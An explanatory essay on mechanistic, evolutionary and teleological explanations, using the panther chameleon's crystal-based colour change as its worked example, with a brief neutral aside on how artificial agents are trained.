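# Teleological, evolutionary and mechanistic explanation: why a chameleon changes colour, and how to explain an artificial agent

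## Why one fact about a chameleon has several explanations

A "why" question can have several true answers of different kinds, and three kinds are common in biology. A mechanistic explanation explains a phenomenon by the parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised. An evolutionary explanation explains a trait by how it arose, spread or persisted in a population, mainly through natural selection. A teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos* ("end" or "goal"), explains a phenomenon by the end it serves, and typically contains the words "in order to". Colour change in chameleons is a good case for comparing the three, because researchers have studied the skin that produces it, chameleons' ancestry and when they use it.

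The panther chameleon (*Furcifer pardalis*) is a lizard from Madagascar. When a mature male meets a rival, the green background of his skin shifts to yellow or orange, his blue patches turn whitish and his red patches brighten. Teyssier, Saenko and colleagues (2015), in *Photonic crystals cause active colour change in chameleons*, report that the change happens within a couple of minutes and is fully reversible.

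The mechanistic explanation is that the chameleon turned yellow because tiny crystals in his skin cells moved further apart and so reflected longer wavelengths of light. The evolutionary explanation is that, among his ancestors, males that could put on a vivid display probably left more offspring than males that could not. The teleological explanation is that he turned yellow to signal to another male. All three can be true at once, and a person can know one without knowing the others.

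In *Teleology*, Tugby takes phrases like "in order to" to express a relation between means and end. Scientists who use them are not implying that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent, so the phrase does not credit the chameleon with a plan. Tugby had always thought a donkey pictured with its top lip curled was in an accidental pose, until he learnt that the movement exposes an organ for sensing pheromones in the air. The phrase also does not require the future to act on the past. Tugby points out that a knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. In the same way, a male chameleon's yellow can be a signal to a rival who has already looked away.

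### The contrast inside a why-question

People ask for an explanation when something puzzles them, and a true statement that doesn't address the puzzle is no help. Thompson, in *Teleological, Causal and Evolutionary Explanation*, imagines someone asking why the needle on a thermometer rose. "Because the room got warmer" is useless to a person who already knew that. A list of every collision between air molecules and the metal inside would be accurate but would leave the person more confused. A helpful answer is that the needle is connected to a metal strip, which expands as it warms. Thompson borrows from the philosopher Larry Wright the point that a why-question gets much of its meaning from an implied contrast between what happened and what the questioner expected instead.

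Someone may want to know why the male is now yellow *rather than green*, as he was a few minutes ago. His genes, his ancestry and the general layout of his skin were the same when he was green, so they can't explain the difference. He is yellow now because a rival has since come into view and the crystals in his skin have moved apart.

If the question is why a panther chameleon *rather than some other lizard* does this, the rival can't explain it, because males of other species meet rivals too. The answer has to come from comparing species. Teyssier and colleagues found that the panther chameleon's skin has two thick layers of iridophores, cells whose crystals produce colour by reflecting some wavelengths more than others. Other lizards have iridophores, but not in two stacked layers with different functions, so the researchers call the arrangement an evolutionary novelty of chameleons. To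 take this further, a biologist would need skin samples from many species and a family tree of those species, but would not need to observe contests.

Someone else may ask why he changes *rather than staying one colour*, meaning what a change of colour achieves that a fixed colour would not. A permanently yellow male would display to everyone all day, including any predator that could pick him out, while a permanently green one would have nothing special to show a rival. O'Day (2008), in *Conspicuous Chameleons*, describes a hypothesis that colour change avoids both problems: the animal flashes a conspicuous pattern at other chameleons and stays camouflaged the rest of the time. Testing this requires knowing who is watching, what their eyes can detect and how being visible harms the chameleon.

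The contrast can also be with another chameleon. Panther chameleons of both sexes and all ages can make their skin lighter or darker, but only adult males can change hue rapidly. So if we ask why this male turned yellow when a juvenile in the same tree would not have, the answer has to include how the skin develops as a male matures.

A single explanation containing every relevant fact would not settle all these questions, because even an observer who knew every fact in the universe would have to pick out the ones that bear on what the questioner wants to know. Thompson gives the example of a superintendent who asks what caused a van accident. The investigator starts with the black ice and goes on to the all-season tyres, the school-board budget that led a mechanic to fit them, and the New York bond-rating agencies that put pressure on the budget. Everything he reports may be correct, but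 he has not done his job, because he has not picked out the facts that answer the superintendent's question.

A fact can have several explanations, but whether each one succeeds is not a matter of taste. Thompson notes that an explanation can fail because it is false or because it is true but answers a different question. The claim that the male turned yellow to match the leaves around him is false if the leaves are green. It is true that he has two layers of iridophores, but he also had them when he was green, so having them doesn't explain why he turned yellow.

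A contrast narrows a question but does not always settle what kind of answer the asker wants. A physicist who asks "Why yellow rather than green?" may want to know about reflected light, while a student of behaviour may want to know what yellow conveys to a rival that green does not. It therefore helps to classify the answers as well as the questions. Three schemes for doing this have shaped how biologists talk.

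### Aristotle's four causes

The oldest scheme is Aristotle's, and Aristotle also happens to have described chameleons. Hladký and Havlíček (2013), in *Was Tinbergen an Aristotelian?*, give textbook definitions of his four causes, which one can try out on the yellow male:

- The efficient cause is the impulse that brings something about. The obvious candidate is the encounter with the rival.
- The material cause is the stuff of which a thing consists, here the skin with its cells, pigments and crystals.
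- The formal cause is the form of a thing, with the characteristics that a general definition would capture. For the chameleon it is whatever makes him a panther chameleon and not some other animal.
- The final cause is the goal or purpose, in this case the display.

Calling these four "causes" is misleading in modern English. Aristotle's word was *aitia*, which Thompson explains as a responsible factor or, more simply, any answer to a why-question. On that reading, Aristotle was listing kinds of explanation. "Cause" later narrowed to mean only what comes before an effect and produces it. A "final cause" then sounded like an event that acts backwards in time to bring about its own beginnings, and many scientists dismissed teleology for that reason.

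Another common objection is that final causes imply a designer. Hladký and Havlíček argue that this objection applies more to Aristotle's later interpreters than to Aristotle himself. The Neoplatonists of late antiquity, and medieval theologians after them, placed his ideas in a world that a first principle had ordered from above. In Aristotle's biological writings, the ends belong to each living thing, whose own nature directs its development and gives it parts that are useful to it. He wanted final causes because he thought organisms were too complex to have come from chance encounters of basic elements, which was the explanation the atomist Democritus had proposed.

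Aristotle treated species as fixed, so his scheme has no place for a historical explanation of how chameleons came to differ from other lizards.

### Mayr's proximate and ultimate causes

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) described biology as two largely separate fields. Functional biologists ask how something works, and experiment on single organisms or their parts. Evolutionary biologists ask why it exists. Mayr warned that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and wrote that evolutionary biologists mean the historical "how come?".

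Mayr's example was a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire that began its migration south on the night of 25 August. He listed four equally legitimate causes. The bird eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. It has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain environmental signals, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it has not, and stays put. The shortening days had made it ready to migrate. And on that day a cold air mass passed over, bringing northerly winds and a sudden drop in temperature. Mayr called the day length and the weather, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes of the migration. He called the winter shortage of food and the inherited disposition the ultimate causes, because natural selection had built them into the species over many thousands of generations.

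Here too, each cause explains a different contrast. The cold front explains why the warbler left that night rather than another, and the warbler's inherited constitution explains why it left and the owl did not.

Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from missing this distinction. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected, citing Gudernatsch's finding that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to leave the water. Mayr saw no conflict, because Loeb was describing a proximate cause and the earlier writers an ultimate one. Biologists have since disputed whether the two kinds of cause can always be clearly separated, but the distinction remains the usual starting point.

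The word "ultimate" can mislead, however. In older writing on teleology, an ultimate end is a final purpose, the thing for the sake of which everything else happens, whereas Mayr's ultimate causes lie in the past and have no aim. Both senses appear on a single page of his article, where he introduces ultimate causes and shortly afterwards quotes a definition of the final cause that includes the phrase "preconceived ultimate goal". Mayr held that a migrating bird or a displaying male acts purposefully, because a program in its genes and nervous system controls what it does, but that natural selection, which produced the program, has no purpose.

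Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, distinguishes the senses with three answers to why we have a heart. The ultimate cause is that hearts gave our ancestors an advantage and selection spread them. The proximate cause is that cells in that part of the embryo turned into heart muscle. The final cause is that the heart pumps blood. In his terms, the ultimate and proximate answers are backward-looking, and the final answer, which refers to what the organ contributes, is forward-looking.

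### Tinbergen's four questions, put to the chameleon

Two years after Mayr's article, Tinbergen set out an agenda for ethology, the biological study of behaviour, in *On aims and methods of ethology* (1963). His four questions concern mechanism, development, survival value and evolution. Hladký and Havlíček trace three of them to the biologist Julian Huxley and credit Tinbergen with adding development. Taborsky (2014) grants that the scheme has guided students of behaviour for five decades, but thinks its influence rests partly on a misunderstanding of the article's purpose. The four questions still work well as a checklist for explaining the chameleon's colour change.

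The mechanistic explanation is that meeting a rival triggers a change in the spacing of crystals in the chameleon's upper layer of iridophores, which changes the colour they reflect.

*Development.* Teyssier and colleagues examined skin from five adult males, four adult females and four juveniles. The upper layer was fully developed only in the adult males, the only group observed to change hue rapidly. This suggests that the layer develops as males mature. But the study was small and compared different animals of different ages. To learn what makes the layer grow, researchers would have to follow individual males as they mature.

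*Survival value.* O'Day describes how male dwarf chameleons, a group of small species in southern Africa, use colour to signal dominance to other males and to court females, and how the loser of a contest switches to a submissive pattern. "Survival value" is a poor name for the benefit, because a display that wins matings can spread even if it does nothing to keep its owner alive.

*Evolution.* Chameleons originated in Africa around 90 million years ago, and their two-layered skin distinguishes them from the other lizards researchers have compared them with. O'Day summarises a study of 21 dwarf chameleon lineages by the biologists Devi Stuart-Fox and Adnan Moussalli, who suggest that chameleons may have evolved a modest ability to change colour first and dramatic changes of hue later.

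The table sets the schemes side by side. The matches with Aristotle are those that Hladký and Havlíček propose.

| Tinbergen's question | Nearest cause in Aristotle | Mayr's term | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Efficient | Proximate | Mechanistic |
| Development | Material | Proximate | Mechanistic, over a lifetime |
| Survival value | Final | Ultimate | Teleological or evolutionary, depending on what the question means |
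| Evolution | Formal | Ultimate | Evolutionary |

The Aristotelian column is the loosest match. Hladký and Havlíček pair form with evolution because both concern what members of a species share and why offspring resemble their ancestors, although Aristotle's forms never evolve. They pair matter with development because, in Aristotle's theory of reproduction, the same form turns out differently in different matter. They concede that his material cause is broader than development, since it also covers the limits a material sets. The chameleon's crystals are made of guanine, which Aristotle would count as part of a material cause and a modern biologist would mention under mechanism.

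Development belongs with mechanistic explanation. Mayr's functional biologist studies how an organism decodes its genetic program, including how it grows from an egg, and Kampourakis uses development as his example of a proximate cause. Explanations of development and of colour change both describe parts that act on one another to produce a result, but they explain different things. The mechanism of colour change explains why a male who already has the right skin turned yellow this afternoon, and development explains how he came to have that skin.

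### What a trait does now and what selection favoured

Survival value is the only question in the table that does not fall under a single heading, because it has two meanings. It can mean the good that colour change does a living chameleon, or the good it did the chameleon's ancestors, which led selection to favour it. Mayr's example of the warbler that would starve in winter mixes the two meanings. When the bird leaves, it has not starved, and the winter that would kill it has not arrived. If food shortage helps to explain its departure, that is because earlier birds that stayed behind died or left fewer young.

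A trait's current use is often what it first evolved for, but not always. The lower layer of iridophores in the panther chameleon may be an exception. Teyssier and colleagues measured how strongly the skin reflects near-infrared light, the part of sunlight just beyond visible red, and calculated that it screens out about 45 per cent of the energy in that range. This is probably useful to panther chameleons, which live in hot, dry, sunny places. But the living species on the oldest branches of the chameleon family tree inhabit dense forest. If the common ancestor did too, the layer probably did not first evolve to protect against the sun. Biologists call a trait that has taken on a new use an exaptation.

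Colour change may also have first evolved for a different use. O'Day reports Stuart-Fox and Moussalli's suggestion that limited colour change may have evolved for camouflage or control of body temperature before some species came to use vivid changes of hue as signals. Observing that these signals work today would not show how colour change began.

Researchers can observe or test a trait's present usefulness in living animals, for instance by checking whether brighter males win more contests. For claims about past selection, they rely on comparisons between related species, family trees and reasoning about environments that no longer exist. "He turns yellow in order to signal" can be a claim about present usefulness or past selection. Kampourakis would allow a biologist to say that a trait exists in order to do something only if selection favoured it for doing that. Other philosophers count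 a trait's current contributions as functions whatever its history, so they could accept the sentence without evidence of past selection.

History and present workings also matter for some machines. Mayr counted a programmed computer among the individuals that can act purposefully, but he had in mind a machine whose responses somebody had written. An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in an environment, such as moves in a game or commands on a computer, and today it is usually a trained neural network. Such a network consists of many numbers, called weights, and a fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input, such as an image or a text, into an output, such as an action or the next word. Training adjusts the weights, which typically start at random values, so that the outputs score better on a chosen measure. An automatic procedure scores some of the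 network's outputs, estimates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. Engineers choose the measure, the training material and the pattern of arithmetic, but they do not write the rules by which the finished agent acts. Training usually stops before people put the agent to work, and from then on its behaviour depends on its trained weights and the inputs it receives.

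## The mechanistic explanation: how chameleon skin changes colour

The male panther chameleon turned yellow because tiny crystals in his skin moved apart. This is the start of a mechanistic explanation, but it leaves out why the distance between crystals affects colour, what the rest of the skin contributes, and how seeing a rival could move crystals inside a skin cell. Biologists understand the optics well but know much less about how the animal controls its skin.

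### What a mechanistic explanation has to contain

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation covers the position, shape and orientation of the parts, and the order, speed and duration of their activities. If the two nerve cells were too far apart, the molecules would not reach the receptors.

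A list of parts explains little without an account of what they do. Machamer and colleagues point out that pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such. Renaming the phenomenon explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives the example of a powder with a "hallucinogenic virtue", a phrase that only repeats that the powder causes hallucinations. Saying that the chameleon turns yellow because he has colour-changing skin would be the same mistake.

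Mechanistic explanations often have gaps. If a mechanism runs from A to B to C, some activity leads from each step to the next, and where nobody can specify that activity, part of the explanation is missing. Scientists tend to fill such gaps with words like "activate" or "cause" until they find out more. In "the sight of a rival triggers a change in the crystals", for example, "triggers" stands in for a chain of events in the eyes, brain, nerves and skin.

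An explanation with no gaps can still be wrong, because a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon may not be the one that does. Researchers therefore test a proposed mechanism by intervening on it. They can block or remove a suspected part and see whether the whole still works, change the part and see whether the whole changes, or activate the whole and observe the part. Craver later called the combination of the last two "mutual manipulability". If the part and the whole each change when the other is changed, that is good evidence that the part belongs to the mechanism.

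### The layers of the skin

Light falling on a panther chameleon's green skin first reaches cells containing yellow pigment, then the upper layer of cells called iridophores. These iridophores contain crystals of guanine, a transparent substance, arranged in the cell's watery fluid in a regular three-dimensional pattern, or lattice. Teyssier and colleagues put the crystals' average diameter at about 127 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), less than a third of the wavelength of blue light. The deeper layer of iridophores contains larger, brick-shaped crystals, which are 200 to 600 nanometres long and much less regularly arranged.

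The skin also has dark pigment cells that make it lighter or darker. Some contain melanin, and others contain a dark-blue pigment that the researchers could not identify. *Dynamic light filtering over dermal opsin as a sensory feedback system* (2023) describes how, in vertebrates generally, motor proteins move packets of pigment along tracks inside the cell. When the packets spread out, the pigment covers a larger area and the skin darkens. When they gather, light reaches the paler tissue underneath.

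Before 2015, biologists generally thought this movement of pigment also caused the chameleon's colour changes. It explains changes in brightness, but it doesn't explain a change from green to yellow well. Teyssier and colleagues filmed males during contests and measured the red, green and blue in each frame. They then divided each value by the total of the three to separate changes in hue from changes in brightness. The hue shifted gradually from the blue end of the spectrum through green towards red, and they thought moving pigment alone was unlikely to produce this.

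They used video partly because a chameleon's skin darkens very quickly when an optical probe touches it, so measuring the colour with a probe would have changed it. However, a video camera does not record ultraviolet light, which matters for colour vision in reptiles. The films are good evidence of how the skin's visible colour shifts, but they do not show how the display looks to another chameleon.

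### Testing the crystals

To find out what the crystals do during a contest, the researchers took a skin sample two millimetres wide from a male within seconds of removing him from his cage, let him confront another male, and took a second sample no more than a centimetre from the first. The chemicals that preserve skin for an electron microscope might also distort it, so they used only samples that had kept their colour. The crystals were the same size in both states, but the distance between them was on average 30 per cent smaller in resting skin than in excited skin, which means it grew by about 43 per cent when the male became excited.

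This comparison involves stimulating the whole animal and observing one part, the crystals. By itself it can't show that the crystals produce the colour, since they might move apart as a side effect of something else that produces it.

The researchers therefore tried to move the crystals directly. They put small pieces of white or yellow skin from excited males into increasingly strong salt solutions, up to six times the normal concentration. A strong salt solution draws water out of cells, which shrinks them and should bring the crystals inside closer together. The light reflected by the skin shifted towards blue, and individual cells gradually passed through the whole visible spectrum, from red to green to blue. This is the opposite of what happens in a contest, as one would expect if the crystals were moving closer together instead of further apart. The pieces of skin had no brain or blood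 supply, so skin can evidently produce the colours by itself once something changes the spacing of the crystals.

The salt experiment has a weakness, though. Drawing water out of a cell also concentrates the fluid around the crystals, which changes how the fluid bends light. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it alters more than one relevant factor.

Teyssier and colleagues used an optical model to isolate the effect of crystal spacing on colour. They calculated which colours a lattice of guanine crystals would reflect, keeping the crystals the same size and varying the distance between them over the range they had measured in real skin. They averaged the results over all directions because the lattices in the skin have no common orientation. The calculated colours closely matched those of the filmed males and of the skin in salt solution. The model treats the lattice as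 perfectly regular and assumes that it reflects certain wavelengths completely, so it is a better guide to hue than to brightness.

Together, the three results make a strong case that the spacing of the crystals controls the hue. The researchers did not do a blocking experiment, in which they would hold the crystals still in a live male and check whether he stays green. His red patches are a rough natural substitute, because cells with red pigment take the place of many of the iridophores there, and the hue hardly changes during a contest.

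Some philosophers object to two-way tests of this kind because the movement of the crystals is part of the skin's change of colour, so it makes no sense to treat the two as separate things that cause each other. Craver, Glennan and Povich respond to such criticism in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argue that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies on the causal path between the mechanism's input and its output, and that the experiments provide evidence that it does. In the chameleon, the input is the arrival of a rival, the output is the light leaving the skin, and the crystals lie in between.

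### Why wider spacing means a longer wavelength

Light is a wave, and each layer of crystals in the lattice reflects a little of it. A wave reflected from the second layer travels further than one reflected from the first, because it goes down to the second layer and back. If the extra distance is exactly one wavelength, the crests of the two waves line up and the waves strengthen each other, so the skin reflects that colour strongly. At most other wavelengths, the reflections partly cancel out. When the layers move apart, the extra distance grows, so the skin strongly reflects a longer wavelength.

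For light that falls straight onto a stack of closely packed spheres, a simple formula gives the wavelength that the stack reflects most strongly:

wavelength = 2 × 0.816 × spacing × average refractive index

The 2 is there because the light travels down and back. The spacing is the distance between the centres of neighbouring crystals. Each crystal sits in the hollow between those below it, as oranges do in a pile, so the distance between layers is only 0.816 times the spacing. The refractive index measures how much a material slows light. It is 1.83 for guanine and 1.33 for the fluid in the cell, and the average depends on how much of the space the crystals fill.

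Teyssier and colleagues measured an average spacing of about 180 nanometres in one set of skin sections. Suppose this is the spacing in resting skin. If it is 30 per cent smaller than in excited skin, the excited spacing is 180 ÷ 0.7, or about 257 nanometres. This second figure is an illustrative calculation, not a result from the study.

| | Resting | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing between crystals | 180 nm | 257 nm |
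| Crystals' share of the space | about 26% | about 9% |
| Average refractive index | about 1.48 | about 1.38 |
| Wavelength reflected most strongly | about 435 nm (blue) | about 579 nm (yellow) |

The spacing increases by 43 per cent but the wavelength by only 33 per cent, because the same crystals now sit in more fluid, which lowers the average refractive index. If the index had stayed at 1.48, the wavelength would have been about 621 nanometres, which is orange-red.

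The formula describes an ideal lattice, in which the crystals are evenly spaced and every layer faces the light. In real skin, the lattices face in many directions and the spacing varies, by roughly 30 nanometres either side of the average in the sections just mentioned. So a cell reflects a range of wavelengths around the main one.

That helps to explain why a resting male is mostly green although his iridophores reflect mostly blue. The light they reflect includes some green, and the yellow pigment above them absorbs violet and blue light but lets green, yellow and red through. Light crosses the pigment on its way in and out, and what is left looks green. Amphibians that would otherwise be green are often blue if a mutation stops them making yellow pigment. When the chameleon's crystals move apart and reflect yellow and orange light, most of it passes through the pigment, and the skin looks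 yellow or orange.

### What the deeper layer does

The deeper iridophores never changed their visible colour in salt solution, so they probably play no direct part in the shift from green to yellow. They seem to mainly affect near-infrared light, which the skin reflects especially strongly at wavelengths between 700 and 1,400 nanometres. This light would otherwise warm the tissues underneath.

In their main text, Teyssier and colleagues say that the skin blocks 45 per cent of the energy in near-infrared light alone. But according to the graph's caption, 548 of every 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre reach deeper tissues, which would mean that the skin blocks about 45 per cent of the energy in sunlight as a whole. Either way, the skin keeps out a good deal of the sun's heat.

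The evidence that the deeper layer is responsible is less direct than the evidence about the upper one. The researchers measured the reflection from the whole skin, not from that layer alone. They analysed microscope images, each set showing more than 100,000 of the deeper crystals, and calculated how crystals arranged that way would scatter light. The calculation matched the shape of the measured reflection between 900 and 2,500 nanometres. The match was poorer below 900 nanometres, which the researchers attributed to leaving the pigments and upper iridophores out of the calculation. They did not remove or alter the deeper layer and measure the difference. They also left open whether chameleons reflect more near-infrared light than other lizards do.

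### From the rival to the skin

This describes what happens in the skin once something moves the crystals. To explain the whole episode, biologists also have to trace the causes back from the crystals' movement to the rival.

The chain begins with the eyes, because males in the films changed colour when another male came into view. But in one film the change was only mild, which Teyssier and colleagues attribute to the other male being dominant. So the response depends on which male is dominant, and presumably the brain has to work that out before the skin changes much.

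Signals from the brain could reach the skin through nerves, through hormones in the blood, or both. The direct evidence for nerves in chameleons dates from 1928. McGowen and Robin report in *Color Change in Chameleons* that Hogben and Mirvish stimulated the spinal nerves of a Cape dwarf chameleon that year and saw its colour change. They intervened partway along the chain, so no rival was needed to trigger the change. *Studies in reptilian colour response*, a 1934 paper from the same laboratory, reports that nearly all the literature on colour change in reptiles up to the end of the nineteenth century was about chameleons. Yet Hogben and Mirvish's was the only new investigation of chameleons published between 1900 and 1934. Because the crystals are too small to see properly with an ordinary light microscope, Hogben and Mirvish could not have known whether the nerves were moving crystals,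 dark pigment or both.

McGowen and Robin write that, on the current view, nerves and hormones together control the colour change. The review *Camouflage through colour change* (2017) reports the same combination in some fish and reptiles, in contrast to squid and octopuses, whose nerves and muscles act directly on the colour cells. The fastest colour changes in animals depend mainly on nerves, but a panther chameleon takes a couple of minutes, and hormones can work that fast, so speed alone doesn't show which is responsible. Stückler, Fuxjager and Preininger (2022), in *Evidence that catecholaminergic systems mediate dynamic colour change during explosive breeding events*, studied a toad whose males gather in large groups to breed and turn from brown to bright yellow. Adrenaline, noradrenaline or the two together turned the toads yellow within minutes, even without other toads or the usual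 signs of the breeding season.

Experiments on fish come closer to showing what happens inside the cell. For *Ultrastructure and regulation of color change in blue spots* (2022), researchers applied noradrenaline, a hormone that nerve endings also release, to pieces of skin from a leopard coral trout, and its black spots turned blue. Forskolin, a drug that raises the level of a messenger molecule called cAMP inside cells, reversed the effect. The paper suggests that noradrenaline lowers cAMP, which makes the dark pigment gather together. That would be a nearly complete chain from nerve to colour, but it works by moving pigment, whereas in the chameleon a lattice of crystals expands. *Neural innervation as a potential trigger of morphological color change* (2020) notes that nerves in fish can also make the crystals in iridophores turn to face a different way, but this is different from moving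 them apart. The fish and toad experiments show what kinds of signal to look for in a chameleon, but not which ones it uses.

The last step, from the signal's arrival at the iridophore to the movement of its crystals, is the least certain. In 2015, Teyssier and colleagues left open which molecules are involved. They suggested that the crystals might move like packets of pigment in other skin cells, perhaps under similar nervous or hormonal control. Another possibility is that water enters the cell and pushes the crystals apart. The salt experiment shows that losing water can shift the colour towards blue, but not that a living chameleon changes colour by moving water in and out of its cells.

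Engineers have copied the optical part of the mechanism without this step. The review *Research Progress of Bioinspired Structural Color in Camouflage* (2024) describes an elastic film containing rows of tiny silica particles, which changes colour when someone stretches or squeezes it. This is further evidence that spacing can control colour, but it doesn't show what changes the spacing in a chameleon, where the force has to come from somewhere inside the skin.

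### Light and temperature

Other things besides rivals affect a chameleon's colour, and different causes may reach the skin by different routes. According to *Camouflage through colour change*, pigment cells in animals can respond to light directly or to signals that begin in the eyes, and the signals from the eyes matter more for camouflage. This makes sense because a patch of skin on a chameleon's back can receive light from the sky but not from the branch underneath. Flap-necked chameleons adjust their colour to their surroundings (Major et al., 2025, *Flap necked chameleons change colour to match their background*), so some information about the background must be reaching their skin.

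Sunlight can have a more local effect. McGowen and Robin describe flap-necked chameleons that climb to the top of a bush in the morning, flatten their bodies and turn one side to the sun. Only that side darkens. A hormone circulating in the blood would reach both sides, so it could not by itself explain the difference. Either the nerves control each side separately or the skin itself responds to light or warmth. Watching chameleons on a bush cannot show whether light or warmth is responsible, because the sunny side gets more of both. An experimenter would have to light one side without heating it, and separately heat it without lighting it.

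Temperature may be an effect of the colour as well as a cause. *The thermal dependence and molecular basis of physiological color change* (2021), a study of another lizard, explains that a rapid change of colour alters how much heat an animal absorbs and reflects. A dark chameleon warms up faster in the morning sun, and McGowen and Robin report that chameleons can turn pale around midday. If warmth itself makes the skin pale, the mechanism is a loop in which dark skin absorbs heat, the heat makes the skin paler, and paler skin absorbs less. The sight of a rival, by contrast, has to act through the eyes and brain, so one animal's skin can take part in several mechanisms.

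Suppose biologists knew every step from light entering the male's eye to light leaving his skin. They could predict which drug or damaged nerve would keep him green. They would know how the sight of a rival moves the crystals, but not why chameleons have nerves and skin that respond this way. If males turned yellow at the sight of a snake instead of a rival, biologists could trace the steps just as completely, even though the response would probably get the chameleons eaten.

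## The evolutionary explanation: what selection favoured colour change

An evolutionary explanation of colour change accounts for the skin and nerves of living chameleons by how well earlier chameleons with different skin and nerves survived and reproduced. For example, a male that turned yellow at the sight of a snake would probably leave few offspring.

### What selection needs

Natural selection changes a population only if individuals vary, for instance in how far a male's hue can shift, if offspring inherit some of that variation, and if having one variant causes individuals to leave more offspring on average. Suppose the brightest males mated most often but were bright only because they had eaten well. Their sons would be no brighter than other males' sons, and the population would stay as it was.

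The simplest formula for one generation of selection is:

new frequency = old frequency × fitness of the variant ÷ mean fitness

Frequency is the share of the population that has the variant, and fitness is the average number of offspring. Suppose 10 per cent of the population has a variant whose carriers leave 1.05 offspring for every one that the others leave. The mean fitness is (0.10 × 1.05) + (0.90 × 1), which is 1.005. The variant's frequency in the next generation is 0.10 × 1.05 ÷ 1.005, or about 10.4 per cent.

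That change is tiny, but it compounds: the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 per cent every generation. For carriers to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1. This 81-fold increase takes about 90 generations, which is less than a century for an animal that breeds at a year old.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in chameleons. It treats each offspring as a copy of one parent, but most chameleons have two, and a trait like hue change probably depends on many genes. Only adult male panther chameleons change hue rapidly, so a gene that improved the display would help only its male carriers. The formula also leaves out genetic drift, which is random change in how common a variant is. In a small population, a useful variant can disappear because the few animals that carry it happen to die.

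The formula also takes the 5 per cent advantage as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes showing that something is explicable from explaining it. The calculation does only the first, by showing that a slightly better display could have spread quickly by evolutionary standards. To explain why colour change evolved, biologists must find out where the advantage came from. The two main candidates are camouflage and signalling.

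### Comparing 21 lineages of dwarf chameleon

Stuart-Fox and Moussalli (2008), in *Selection for Social Signalling Drives the Evolution of Chameleon Colour Change*, tested the two candidate explanations against each other. They studied all 14 species of southern African dwarf chameleon then described and seven other genetically distinct populations, 21 lineages in total. Some of these lineages change colour much more than others, so the researchers could look for other differences between them.

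If selection for camouflage produced the differences in how much lineages change colour, lineages that live among more varied backgrounds should change more, because they have more colours to match. If selection for signalling produced them, lineages that change more should have displays that contrast more with the vegetation and have more contrast between adjacent parts of the body.

The researchers placed pairs of males on a perch in their natural habitat. When one male displayed and the other fled or swung to the underside of the branch, they measured the light reflected from the top, middle and bottom of each animal's flank. They set each male against several opponents to record both his dominant and his submissive colours, and obtained both for an average of five or six males per lineage. They measured colour change as the difference between the two. They also measured the leaves, branches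 and grass where the chameleons lived.

A spectrometer records light, not what an animal sees, so they then modelled the eyes of chameleons and birds. Both have four types of cone, the cells that detect colour, and one of these types responds to ultraviolet or violet light. For each patch of skin or leaf, the researchers calculated how strongly the light would stimulate each type. They turned the four results into shares of the total, which removes differences in brightness, and used the shares as coordinates. The contrast in hue between patches a and b is then the distance between two points:

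contrast = √[(uₐ − u_b)² + (sₐ − s_b)² + (mₐ − m_b)² + (lₐ − l_b)²]

Here u, s, m and l are the shares for the ultraviolet or violet, short-, medium- and long-wavelength cones. The model weights all four types equally and leaves out how the brain compares their signals.

Two closely related lineages may both change colour dramatically just because their common ancestor did, so counting them as separate cases would count one evolutionary change twice. To avoid this, the researchers compared the two branches at each fork in the family tree. They subtracted one branch's values for colour change and display conspicuousness from the other's, and checked whether the branch with more colour change also had the more conspicuous display. A tree with 21 tips has 20 forks, so this gave them 20 comparisons.

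The lineages with the greatest changes of hue had the displays that contrasted most with the vegetation. The researchers report the strength of each relationship as r², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For contrast with the vegetation, r² was 0.30 at the top of the flank, 0.54 in the middle and 0.36 at the bottom. Colour change was also related, more weakly (r² = 0.18), to contrast between neighbouring parts of the body, but not to the variety of backgrounds.

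Lineages in dense undergrowth, such as heath and grassland, changed colour less in the middle of the flank. Their submissive colours stood out more than those of other lineages, so there was a smaller gap between their submissive and dominant colours. This result doesn't support the camouflage explanation. If bright displays were more dangerous in dense undergrowth, the dominant colours there should have been less conspicuous to birds, and in the bird model they weren't.

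### Problems with the comparison

The way Stuart-Fox and Moussalli measured colour change makes some correlation with conspicuousness likely, whatever selection favoured. They measured colour change as the distance between a male's dominant and submissive colours, and conspicuousness as the distance between his dominant colour and the colour of the vegetation. Both measures therefore depend on the dominant colour, and if the submissive colour is close to that of the vegetation, they are almost the same.

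A toy calculation shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose that colour were a single number, that the dominant colour always had the highest value, and that dominant, submissive and background colours varied independently and by the same amount. The two distances would then correlate with an r² of 0.25 through arithmetic alone. This suggests that zero is the wrong baseline for judging an r² of 0.30, although 0.25 is not an estimate for the dwarf chameleons, because real colours have more dimensions and don't all vary equally. The r² of 0.54 for the middle of the flank is more impressive.

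The researchers had good reasons for their choice. A chameleon's "resting" colour is hard to measure, because an animal just caught and put on a perch may be reacting to the handling. Dwarf chameleons also change colour more in contests than when they see a model predator. Still, a separate measure of ability would make a better test. Researchers could, for example, take skin samples from each lineage and record the range of hues the skin passes through in salt solution, as Teyssier and colleagues did with panther chameleons.

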